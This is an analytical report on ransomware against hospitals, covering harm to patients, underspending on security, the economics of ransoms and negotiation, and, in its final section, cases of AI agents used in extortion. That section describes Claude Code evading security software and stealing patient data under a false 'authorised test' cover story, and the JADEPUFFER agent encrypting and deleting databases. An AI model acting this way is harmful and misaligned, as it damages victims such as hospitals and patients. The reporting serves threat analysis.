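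Longer ambulance journeys and overstretched staff could both explain the worse outcomes. The average number of admitted patients waiting in the emergency department for a bed rose from 14.5 to 25. But the patients may also have been sicker to begin with. The share of all cardiac arrests with a heart rhythm that a defibrillator can correct was 33% before the attack, 21% during it and 47% afterwards, and patients with those rhythms are much more likely to recover. However, delays could also have caused the drop during the attack, because these rhythms deteriorate within minutes without treatment. The researchers lacked complete data on journey times and on whether bystanders had attempted resuscitation.

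### Effects across whole hospital markets

The San Diego findings come from one attack, but Neprash and colleagues' working paper covers many. It repeats their Medicare event study for whole referral regions, comparing regions that contained an attacked hospital with other regions in the same state. Emergency visits in the regions with an attacked hospital stayed level for five weeks. This implies that neighbouring hospitals absorbed nearly all the displaced visits, because the regional total would have fallen if those patients had gone without care.

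Neighbouring hospitals also took in displaced inpatients, but perhaps not those who needed the most complicated treatment. Inpatient revenue across the region fell by 4.4% in the first week, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay report in the *Supplemental Appendix* to the published paper that the average complexity of inpatient treatment in these markets also fell by about 4% that week.

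Attackers hit only about 4% of US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, but about one in four hospital markets contained a victim. The market figure measures exposure to spillovers, not observed harm. The extra load on each neighbouring hospital is probably usually smaller than it was in San Diego. In the eight Californian attacks that Abouk and Powell studied, emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose by up to 7%, and admissions there did not change, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds* (2024).

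Neprash and colleagues found no rise in mortality at neighbouring hospitals, either among patients who were already there when the attack began or among those admitted during its first week. For patients already there, the published appendix gives an estimated change of 0.13 percentage points across all the other hospitals in the referral region, with a 95% range of about −0.2 to 0.4. At the nearest neighbours, where crowding should be worst, the estimate is 0.03 points, but the range runs from −0.9 to 0.9, and its upper end is about 70% of the rise at the attacked hospitals. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against a large rise in deaths across the region, but its estimate for the nearest hospitals is too imprecise to rule one out there.

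These results can be reconciled with the cardiac arrest study. If the 22 San Diego patients had survived at the previous month's rate of 40%, about nine would have lived instead of four. The two emergency departments admitted 1,722 patients that month, so five extra deaths would raise the overall death rate by roughly 0.3 percentage points. A study of general mortality could easily miss an increase of that size, even though survival after cardiac arrest would have fallen by more than half. It would also miss patients who survived with brain damage.

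The attacks also differed in severity. The Medicare results are averages that include many mild attacks, while Scripps lost normal service at four large hospitals for a month. The Scripps attack falls within the Medicare study's period and is presumably part of its sample, but one severe case has little effect on the average. The San Diego researchers could study an unusually bad attack because they worked nearby. It seems likely that a typical attack causes crowding at nearby hospitals and few if any extra deaths, while a long outage at a large hospital system can seriously harm emergency patients elsewhere. The conclusion about long outages depends heavily on the San Diego evidence.

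### Synnovis and London's blood tests

Diverting patients works only if neighbouring hospitals have working services. When a shared supplier fails, the hospitals that rely on it may all lose the same service at once. Synnovis, the London pathology firm, is a partnership between the company SYNLAB and two NHS trusts, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital. Synnovis (2025) reports that a ransomware attack on 3 June 2024 affected almost all of its computer systems.

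The hospitals still had their doctors and operating theatres, but surgeons need blood tests and matched blood. In the second week, the two trusts postponed 320 planned procedures and more than 1,294 outpatient appointments. Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024) reports that the postponements included 111 cancer treatments and that 46 organs went to other trusts. Many family doctors could not order blood tests at all.

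By the sixteenth week, the trusts were postponing only about a dozen appointments and procedures a week. They had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures in total, according to unvalidated figures in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Blood transfusion systems were still not fully restored, and the NHS was still appealing for type O donors. Synnovis had restored all its services by December, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*, so the full recovery took about six months.

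The Synnovis attack is also one of the few with a count of harmed patients. The Independent, citing the Health Service Journal, reports nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patients were harmed in about 170 of them. The harm was severe in one, moderate in 14 and low in the rest. The count may be this detailed partly because the attack hit the laboratory company, so hospital staff could still report incidents on their own systems. It is still likely to be incomplete, because the effects of a delayed cancer diagnosis may take years to appear.

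In June 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient's death was linked to the attack. Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) reports that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. This is a firmer link than German prosecutors could establish in Düsseldorf, but it does not show that the patient would have lived if the result had arrived on time.

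Synnovis and the NHS trusts decided together not to pay the ransom, Computer Weekly reports. The attackers, a group called Qilin, had also stolen data. The cancelled appointments were all in south-east London, but the data theft affected patients further away. Synnovis took more than a year to work out whose records Qilin had taken. In June 2026, a hospital trust in Essex became the latest to confirm that its patients were among the victims (Scroxton, 2026, *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*).

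Patients can depend on suppliers that handle nothing medical. On 2 November 2026, a cyber incident at a refrigeration company affected cold-room controls at three sites of France's national blood service, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Cyber incident at blood service highlights importance of cybersecurity in healthcare* (2026). It is unclear whether this was ransomware.

### Change Healthcare and hospitals' income

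Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, passes bills from hospitals, clinics and pharmacies to insurers. After a ransomware attack on it in February 2024, many providers whose own computers still worked could not submit claims or receive payment for care they had already given. Some were at risk of missing payroll, and the federal agency that runs Medicare set up an emergency programme to advance them money, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

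UnitedHealth disconnected the systems on 21 February and began restoring claims processing in mid-March, though some services took months longer. Unlike Synnovis, UnitedHealth paid the ransom, which was $22 million in bitcoin. Andrew Witty, then its chief executive, told a Senate committee that the decision to pay had been his.

The harm to patients is much less clear than in London. In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 74% of responding hospitals reported direct effects on patient care, including delays while insurers authorised treatment. The survey did not count injuries, and the hospitals were asking for government help at the time. A clinic short of cash may cut its hours or delay hiring, but nobody is likely to trace a patient's later illness to a payment company.

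### Why hospitals spend too little on security

Scripps had good reasons to avoid an attack, but the crowding at UC San Diego was not a cost to Scripps. A simple model shows why this matters. Let p(s) be the yearly probability of a disruptive attack if a hospital spends s dollars on security, L the hospital's own loss from an attack, and E the loss to everyone else. A hospital that considers only its own finances increases spending until the last dollar saves it one dollar of expected loss:

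−p′(s) × L = 1

For society as a whole, the right level of spending satisfies

−p′(s) × (L + E) = 1

If each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, the hospital stops too early whenever E is positive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that better security would cost $1 million a year and cut the yearly probability of an attack from 4% to 2%. If an attack would cost the hospital $30 million, the security would save the hospital an expected $600,000 a year, which is less than its price. If the attack would also cost other people $40 million, the total expected saving would be $1.4 million a year, so the security would be worth buying once everyone's losses are counted.

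E is hard to estimate. It includes losses such as longer waits, worse recoveries and cancelled treatment. The cost of treating the diverted patients is a poor measure of these losses, because insurers pay the neighbouring hospitals for much of that work and the money mostly moves from one hospital to another. E also includes some of the harm to the attacked hospital's own patients, since a patient who is injured but never sues costs the hospital little.

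Most of the attacked hospitals in the Medicare study were non-profits, and their managers presumably care about patients beyond the effect on revenue. That narrows the gap between what a hospital spends on security and what would be best for the whole area. But a manager choosing between a new scanner and better backups can see the patients who need the scanner, while the neighbouring hospitals that would benefit from the backups don't contribute to the budget and probably don't know what the hospital spends.

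Owning part of a supplier might help hospitals get better security from it. The two trusts that suffered most from the Synnovis attack were part-owners of the company, so they had a motive to demand good security and some power to get it. Change Healthcare's customers had much less influence. A small clinic can ask a payment company about its security, but it can't easily check the answer or negotiate better terms.

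Neprash and colleagues conclude that hospitals should have to meet minimum security standards, and the spillovers are a good reason to require them. But if attackers who fail at a well-defended hospital move on to the next one, part of the benefit of security comes from shifting attacks to another hospital, and E could be smaller than it looks, or even negative. How often this happens depends on whether attackers are limited by time or by the number of vulnerable hospitals.

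## How attackers make money from ransomware

An attacker who fails at one hospital will try another only if the next attempt seems worth the trouble. Most attempts probably earn nothing, so an occasional ransom has to cover the cost of all the failures. A simple equation gives an affiliate's expected profit from one attempt:

Profit = q × p × R × (1 − f) − c

Here q is the chance that the affiliate encrypts a victim's important systems or steals data worth paying for. The payment rate, p, is the share of such victims who pay, and R is the average amount they pay. The ransomware operator and money launderers take a share f of the ransom. The cost of the attempt, c, includes the affiliate's own time.

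Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even payment, which is the average ransom an affiliate needs to avoid losing money:

R = c / (q × p × (1 − f))

Suppose an affiliate buys access to a network for $440 and spends 64 hours on the attack, valuing the time at $40 an hour. The cost of the attempt, c, is then $3,000. Suppose also that one attempt in five gives the affiliate leverage over the victim, a quarter of those victims pay, the average payment is $150,000, and the affiliate loses 30% of it. The access price and average payment are similar to recent figures, but the other assumptions are little better than guesses. The affiliate would earn an average of 0.2 × 0.25 × $150,000 × 0.7 = $5,250 per attempt, for a profit of $2,250, although 19 attempts in 20 would bring in nothing. The table changes one assumption at a time.

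| Assumption | Expected profit | Break-even payment |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $2,250 | $86,000 |
| Only 15% of victims pay | $150 | $143,000 |
| Access costs $1,430 | $1,260 | $114,000 |
| The attempt takes half as many hours | $3,530 | $49,000 |
| The risk of arrest adds $1,000 to the cost | $1,250 | $114,000 |

The last row is the risk of prison, expressed in dollars. If one attempt in 1,000 leads to an arrest, and the affiliate would pay $1 million to avoid one, the expected cost is $1,000 per attempt. It may be close to zero for an affiliate in a country that does not prosecute or extradite ransomware criminals.

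In practice, the terms affect one another. A higher demand raises the ransom, R, but makes victims more likely to refuse. Staying longer in the network takes more of an affiliate's time, but the affiliate may find and destroy the backups, which raises p, the probability that the victim pays.

The chance of gaining leverage, q, is the hardest term to measure. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by a security company, covers 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of these attacks and demanded money without encrypting anything in another 2%. In the health care edition of the previous year's survey, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025* (2025), the figures were 34% and 12%. Both surveys cover only victims, so they leave out failed attempts, such as when an affiliate buys a stolen password that no longer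 works. If every attempt counts, q must be well below these figures.

### What it costs to get in

Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. The figures come from Darkweb IQ, a company that monitors criminal markets, which attributes the fall to automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen passwords. Darkweb IQ also says that much of the cheap access is of limited use, and that control over a large company's whole network still sells at a premium. The price of access that leads to a ransom may therefore have fallen less than the average.

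Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that initial access brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, while victims paid $820 million in ransoms. It calls this 58-to-1 ratio a substantial return on investment, which seems too generous because many attackers get in without a broker and the calculation leaves out everyone's labour. Chainalysis also found that unusually large payments to brokers tend to come about 30 days before rises in ransom payments, which gives a rough idea of how long it takes to turn access into money.

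Some attackers now offer far more than $439 for access. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of the ransom for access through the employee's work computer. On a payment of $400,000, that would be $60,000. The gang would owe the money only if the victim paid, so the bribe belongs in f, not c, and a failed attempt would cost the gang little.

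Ransomware gangs have taken on new costs over the past decade, according to Coveware, which handles ransomware cases for victims. About a decade ago, small groups wrote their own ransomware, carried out the attacks and kept the proceeds. Once attackers began stealing data too, they had to pay for storage, for websites to publish it on, and for people to call and harass victims. Affiliates took most of each ransom, and some demanded a larger share. Police action adds to these costs even when nobody is arrested, because gangs have to replace the servers and laundering services they lose.

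### More victims, but not more money

It is safer to describe attackers' income from ransomware as flat between 2024 and 2025 than as falling. Chainalysis's estimate of $820 million for 2025 is 8% below its figure of $892 million for 2024, but the difference may disappear as the company identifies more payments. Its first estimate for 2024 was only $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to rise in the same way and approach or pass $900 million.

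Over the same year, the number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by 50%, so income per claimed victim fell by about 39%. The count has kept growing. For the third quarter of 2026, the security company Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026). Another company, GuidePoint, counted 2,760, up 75% from a year earlier, according to *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026).

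Falling costs could explain why criminals attack more even though each victim brings in less. If access is cheap, attacks that used to lose money become worthwhile, and newcomers keep joining until the average attempt makes little profit. GuidePoint counted a record 112 active groups, up from 76 a year earlier, which fits this explanation.

But part of the rise may come from fewer victims paying. Hinton notes that gangs often remove paying victims from their websites. If the payment rate fell from 50% to 25%, the number of non-payers in every 100 attacks would rise from 50 to 75, and the published count could grow by half with no change in the number of attacks. Some gangs also repost old victims or copy names from one another. The number of claimed victims is therefore a poor measure of criminal activity.

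### How many victims pay

Most sources report that only a minority of victims pay, but they cover different groups of victims. Coveware's figures, including those in its reports on the first two quarters of 2026, *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) and *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, come from its own clients. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) combines Dutch police records with the files of a company that helps victims recover.

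| Source | Victims counted | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Claimed victims worldwide, apparently, 2025 | 28% |
| Coveware | Its clients, first quarter of 2026 | 23% |
| Coveware | Clients who suffered only data theft, second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
| Hinton | 29 GuidePoint clients that negotiated, third quarter of 2026 | just under 21% |
| Meurs and colleagues | 481 Dutch organisations, 2019–2022 | 24.7% |
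| Sophos | 1,214 organisations with encrypted data, 2026 survey | 48% |

Sophos's figure is much higher mainly because it leaves out the 41% of victims in its survey that stopped the attackers before they encrypted anything, and so had the least reason to pay. The 48% who paid are about 583 organisations. If none of the others paid, that is 27% of all 2,158 victims, which is close to the other estimates.

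This does not explain the whole gap. In the third quarter of 2025, Coveware confirmed encryption in nearly nine out of ten of its cases, but only 23% of its clients paid. Those clients had hired a firm that argues strongly against paying, at least for the deletion of data, while Sophos surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, whether or not they had expert help. Some respondents may also misremember or misreport a payment. A payment rate between a quarter and a half seems a reasonable guess for hospitals whose data an affiliate has already encrypted.

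The downward trend in payment rates is clearer. Coveware's overall rate reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026. It rose slightly in the third, but nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Chainalysis's rate fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The last drop may turn out to be smaller, because Chainalysis is still adding payments to its 2025 total.

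### How much they pay

The median payment in Chainalysis's data rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Since the total hardly changed, victims must have made fewer but larger payments. If many small businesses stopped paying, for example, the median would rise even if nobody paid more.

Coveware's clients pay more than this, perhaps because a small business asked for $10,000 is unlikely to hire a negotiator. Their median payment was $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and the average was $1.88 million. In the third quarter, the median rose to $400,000 and the average fell to $1.03 million. Because the figures change so much between quarters, a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

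The average is the right figure for R, since a few enormous ransoms can make up for many refusals. But using $1.88 million in the example above would give a profit of more than $60,000 per attempt, which is far too optimistic because the largest payments come from victims that gangs chose carefully and spent much more than $3,000 on. Coveware distinguishes these gangs from those that attack medium-sized organisations in large numbers and ask for less. In its view, the targeted attacks cost substantially more and lead to payment less often.

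### Selling silence

Data extortion avoids the work of encrypting a network, but victims have become reluctant to pay for a promise that their stolen data won't be published. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) examines five campaigns by the Clop gang. In each, Clop used a previously unknown flaw in widely used business software to steal data from many organisations at once. Coveware estimates that about 25% of more than 100 victims paid in 2021, close to 20% of 100 to 150 in early 2023, and about 2.5% of 2,000 to 3,000 later that year. None of Coveware's clients paid in 2024, and the 2025 campaign did little better.

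Coveware concludes that the economics worsened for Clop with each campaign. But its own estimates imply 50 to 75 payments (2.5% of 2,000 to 3,000 victims), probably more than in either earlier campaign. Clop's main expense was the flaw, which reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars in 2021. At $300,000, the flaw would cost $3,000 per victim for 100 victims, but only $120 per victim for 2,500. A low payment rate therefore offers limited protection if an attacker can reach enough victims cheaply. The business would stop if no one paid, and Clop's payment rate may now be close to zero.

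The kind of data stolen also affects how much victims will pay. In 2026 the Silent Ransom Group allegedly took $207 million from 27 law firms in six months without encrypting a file (Paganini, 2026, *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*). That is an average of about $7.7 million per firm. Clients pay law firms to keep secrets, so a firm may pay a great deal to hide a theft. Someone leaked the group's internal chats, which exposed several of the victims anyway.

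Patient records are also very sensitive, and in Sophos's 2025 survey health care had the highest rate of extortion without encryption. But a US hospital has to report the theft of patient data whether or not it pays, so it can't buy the same secrecy as a law firm, only a promise that the criminals will delete the files. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026, according to Coveware, a ransom was purportedly paid after a theft from the software company Klue, and a different criminal group then turned out to have samples of the same data.

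As data extortion declines, Coveware expects some gangs to return to encryption because it gets more victims to pay. That would be bad for hospitals, because encryption is what stops them from treating patients. The evidence for a return is mixed so far. Sophos found that the share of attacks ending in encryption rose from 50% in its 2025 survey to 56% in its 2026 survey, while Coveware saw fewer cases reach encryption in the second quarter of 2026.

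### What a hospital would be willing to pay

The most a hospital should pay, looking only at its own interests, is roughly

W = k × B + s × D − H

where B is the loss it avoids by restoring its systems with the attackers' key instead of without it, and k is the chance that the key works. D is the damage that publication of the data would do, s is the amount by which payment reduces the chance of publication, and H covers the costs of paying, such as legal risk.

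As an invented example, suppose an outage costs a hospital $200,000 a day, and that without backups it needs 25 days to rebuild its systems, or 10 with a decryption key. The key then saves $3 million, or $2.7 million after allowing for a 10% chance that it fails. If good backups would let the hospital recover in 11 days without the key, the key is worth only $180,000, with the same allowance for failure. The 10% is close to the rate in the Dutch cases that Meurs and colleagues describe, where three of the 119 victims who paid never received a key and eight received one that at first worked badly or not at all.

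Meurs and colleagues found that victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate or to pay. Among health care organisations with encrypted data, 63% of those whose backups the attackers had compromised paid, compared with 27% of the others, according to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2024*. The median demand was $4.4 million for organisations with compromised backups and $1.3 million for the others. Backups probably do not account for all of this difference, since attackers who reach the backups have usually done more damage elsewhere.

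Danger to patients gives a hospital more reason to pay, provided that its managers count that danger as a loss. Coveware finds that interruption of the victim's work is the strongest driver of payment, and interruptions at hospitals are among the most harmful. Surveys don't show, however, that hospitals pay more often than other victims. Among health care organisations whose data was encrypted, the share that paid was 61% in Sophos's 2022 survey, 41% in 2023, 53% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. In 2026 it was about 45%, slightly below the average for all sectors. Each figure is based on a few hundred organisations at most, and the 2025 figure on only 99, so the changes from year to year may be largely noise.

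Health care organisations do not seem to pay unusually large sums either. Their median payment in the 2025 survey was $150,000, the lowest of any sector and a tenth of the previous year's, though only 36 organisations reported a payment. The urgency may still raise payments, but tight budgets and public ownership may offset this. These surveys mix hospitals with other health care providers and leave out organisations with fewer than 100 employees.

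Insurers contributed to 77% of the ransoms that health care organisations paid but supplied only 19% of the money, according to Cybersecurity Asia's *Two-Thirds of Healthcare Organisations Hit by Ransomware*. Meurs and colleagues found no evidence that insured victims paid more often. Insured victims did get smaller discounts on the ransom, perhaps because attackers who learn of a policy expect the insurer to pay.

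### How the two sides settle on a price

The break-even payment determines whether an attack is worth starting, but the attacker will accept less once talks begin, because it has already spent most of c. Almost any payment is better than none, though a gang known for giving in will get less from its next victim. The hospital won't knowingly pay more than W, so there may be a wide range of prices that both sides prefer to walking away. If both sides were equally patient and knew each other's limits, standard bargaining theory would put the price halfway between those limits. In practice, both hide their limits, and the hospital is usually in more of a hurry.

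In the spring of 2020, attackers encrypted the files of a small clinic in the American Midwest and demanded $1.5 million, according to Levi, in *Ransomware attacks against hospitals put patients' lives at risk, researchers say*. The clinic called Karen Sprenger, a negotiator at the security firm LMG Security, late on a Friday afternoon. By Sunday morning the attackers had come down to $500,000. Sprenger offered $435,000, expecting to settle at about $450,000, and they accepted at once, according to Tradeoffs (2023). A broker helped buy the bitcoin with the clinic's credit card, and the clinic was running again by the end of Monday.

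The attackers accepted the clinic's offer quickly, which suggests that they would have taken less. But the clinic had patients missing treatment for cancer and kidney failure, and another day of bargaining might have saved money while delaying their care further. The harm that delay does to patients is a health care provider's main weakness in a negotiation, and the attackers presumably know it.

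Attackers try to work out what a victim can afford. They commonly ask for about 1% to 5% of a victim's annual revenue, and sometimes proportionally more from small organisations, according to Intel 471. A negotiator for a small rural hospital can reply that the hospital wants its systems back but doesn't have a million dollars (Yellowstone Public Radio, 2021). That argument is harder for a large institution to make. Hackers who demanded $3 million from the University of California, San Francisco, pointed to its billions in annual revenue and rejected an offer of about $1.02 million. According to SecureWorld, the university first offered $780,000 and eventually settled for $1.14 million.

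Discounts this large are not typical. In Sophos's 2026 survey, the median payment among victims who paid was 90% of the original demand, and 18% paid more than the attackers first asked for. In Axios' *Negotiating with ransomware gangs works, survey finds* (2025), 47% of the companies that paid less than the demand credited negotiation, while 45% said outside pressure, such as police action or bad press, made the attackers ask for less.

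Meurs and colleagues also studied 237 negotiations that had become public. No victim paid in exchanges of ten messages or fewer. In exchanges of more than 100 messages, 86% of victims obtained a lower price, with a median discount of 66%, and about 46% paid. Victims who intend to pay have more reason to keep talking, so writing more messages may not be enough to get a discount. In the Dutch cases, talks that lasted more days were less likely to end in payment.

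Attackers sometimes demand more money after a victim pays. This happened to at least nine of the 119 Dutch victims who paid. One organisation paid about €10,000, but the attackers then claimed that the price was per server and asked for roughly €1.3 million more. The organisation refused and spent €2.5–3.5 million on recovery instead.

Even when paying works, W leaves out the harm to future victims. UnitedHealth's $22 million payment after the attack on Change Healthcare could easily have been worthwhile if it shortened the disruption, since the company stood to lose far more. But as a guest on Boise State Public Radio (2024) pointed out, such a payment also rewards the attackers and encourages them to attack another hospital. Each ransom raises the p and R that affiliates expect from the next victim, which is the main economic argument for banning payments.

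## What AI agents have done in extortion attacks

In the worked example of an affiliate's costs, the affiliate's own time accounted for $2,560 of the $3,000 spent on each attempt. AI agents could change the economics of ransomware mainly by doing some of the affiliate's work. Since August 2025, several companies have described criminals who used agents to break into networks, steal data and sometimes encrypt it. In one case, the victims included health care providers, but the criminal only stole their data and left their systems running. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly attributed the encryption of a hospital's systems to an autonomous AI agent.

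### Data extortion with Claude Code

The first detailed case comes from the *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to extort money from organisations in government, health care, the emergency services and religion. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month.

Claude did much of the technical work. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find vulnerable ones, collected passwords, and helped the criminal move through the victims' networks. When security software blocked a tool, Claude disguised it or wrote a new one. It also copied and sorted the stolen files, which included patient information.

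The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that included preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security tests. Claude made some decisions itself within those instructions, including which data to take. Anthropic describes Claude both as an operator and as a source of guidance, so it is not entirely clear how closely the criminal supervised the intrusions. *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, an August 2026 assessment by the security company ZeroFox, describes a human directing the campaign throughout.

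Claude also read the victims' financial records, suggested ransom amounts, and wrote notes that quoted each victim's own figures and gave a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. The use of financial records could weaken victims in negotiations, because a small hospital's claim that it can't afford the ransom is less useful if the attacker has already read its accounts.

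Anthropic knows about the case because the criminal was a customer, and it banned the accounts when it found them. The case shows that one person could threaten many organisations quickly. Anthropic does not report that any victim paid, so it is unclear whether the campaign made money.

A different criminal used Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). The seller apparently could not have produced working ransomware without the model. The buyers still had to carry out the attacks, which limits how much the model's help changed.

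In 2025, spies relied on AI agents more heavily than extortionists did. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets. According to ZeroFox, Claude carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

### What most attackers use Claude for

Companies tend to publish their most striking cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looks more broadly at 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies 13,873 recorded actions by attack stage.

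Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to hide code from security software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, the stage where an agent could probably save an affiliate the most skilled work. Lack of access to agents doesn't explain the low figure, since 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, mainly for programming.

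The pattern may be changing. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, and the share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users asked for less help with phishing and building malware, and more with tasks inside a network, such as finding user accounts and automatically copying data out.

The rise in risk scores is weaker evidence than it looks. The score adds together the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the possible impact, so it doesn't measure whether attacks succeeded. The scoring also gives the most weight to activities such as lateral movement, which at least partly explains why accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic may also have become better at detecting serious misuse. They included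 only accounts with enough detail to classify, and most of those users were probably not ransomware affiliates.

### JADEPUFFER

In late June 2026, an AI agent broke into an organisation's database server, encrypted part of its contents and left a ransom note. Michael Clark, who directs threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, calls this the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a language model (Clark 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). Sysdig named the attacker JADEPUFFER.

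The agent entered through an internet-facing server whose software had a well-known flaw, for which the developers had published a fix more than a year earlier. It searched that server for passwords and keys, looked for other machines it could reach, and then attacked the real target, a database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, and then deleted entire databases. Sysdig recorded more than 600 separate pieces of code sent by the agent during the operation.

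Clark's best evidence that no person was typing is how the agent corrected a mistake. The agent had created an administrator account for itself but could not log in. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it sent 15 lines of code that removed the faulty account and created a working one, and it logged in 11 seconds later. A person would have needed to read the error, find the cause and write the correction in those 31 seconds. The agent recovered from other errors in the same way, with corrections that fitted the cause of each.

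Clark also points to comments in the code that explained why the agent was attacking each database, which human attackers rarely write. These comments suggest that a model wrote the code, but they don't show whether a person was supervising the model. The agent also acted on ordinary text that someone had planted on the first server, which a fixed script could not have understood. This and the speed of the corrections are fairly strong evidence that a model controlled the intrusion.

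In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says that a human chose the victim, set up the servers that supported the attack and pointed the agent at its target. "End to end" is therefore a fair description of the intrusion, but not of the whole criminal operation.

The attack was also poorly designed as extortion. The agent generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The key might conceivably have survived in a log of the agent's session, since an agent reads the output of its own commands, but it would not have restored the deleted databases. ZeroFox mentions another 2026 case, the Sicarii ransomware, in which an error introduced by AI reportedly made recovery impossible even with a working decryption program. Because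 of faults like these, a hospital that pays a ransom may still not recover its data.

It is also unclear whether the attacker could have collected a ransom. The Bitcoin address in the note appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case a payment would have gone to a stranger. But the address also works. It has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and someone immediately moves each deposit elsewhere, so the operator could have supplied it on purpose.

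Nobody knows where the agent got the password for the database server. Sysdig did not see the agent take it from the victim's systems. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in, which would mean that a human did one of the harder parts of the attack.

The theft of data is also unproven. According to a comment in the agent's code, it had copied the databases to another server before deleting them, but Clark found no evidence of this. According to the ransom note, the attacker had also encrypted customer data, but the recorded commands encrypted configuration records and deleted the databases. Victims may have to be even more suspicious of an agent's claims than of a human criminal's, since the agent's operator may not know whether they are true.

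*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the same attacker returned in July with a purpose-built encryption program that mainly targeted AI model files. The program protected its keys in the standard way, so the attacker could decrypt the files after payment. When the agent failed to download the program onto the machine, it worked around the failure in less than six minutes by writing and revising a series of scripts. Clark again saw no data theft. It is unclear how much of the new program a person wrote, but the problem with the keys had lasted only about three weeks.

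Two details in Clark's posts suggest that the first server may have been a decoy that Sysdig used to record attackers. He mentions a "jail" in which the agent's files were captured, and he refers to the planted text. A decoy would explain how Sysdig could record so much and why the attacker found the same flaw still open in July. If the server was a decoy, the July attack would be weaker evidence of danger to real organisations, although Clark describes the database server in the June attack as a victim's production system.

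All of this rests on one company's account. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that neither the victim, the police nor any other security firm had confirmed it, and that Sysdig sells products to detect this kind of attack. Brandefense, another security company, still described it as a single-vendor report in October. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes an analyst at the security firm Expel who thought the operator looked distinctly unskilled. That seems right, but the operator still destroyed a database, and losing its records would harm a hospital whether or not the attacker could collect any money.

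### Data theft within hours

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main extortion cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it.

In one attack on a business software company, these affiliates began stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, they started with a single stolen developer credential and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied login tokens covering more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

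Typically, the operator gave the agent a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open. Operators often did not understand the victim's systems themselves. The agent explored the system and wrote and ran its own scripts until it had finished, which is close to the work that makes lateral movement expensive.

People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents found, and turned the stolen data into money. Anthropic adds that some of the most serious break-ins occurred in operations where a human directed every step, so more autonomy did not necessarily mean more damage.

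It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI, because Anthropic does not compare these times with those of similar attacks done by hand. A criminal with a working administrator password can sometimes steal a great deal of data in an afternoon without AI. The attacks were also simpler than encrypting a hospital's systems, because stealing data from a cloud service doesn't require reaching every server in a building or destroying the backups.

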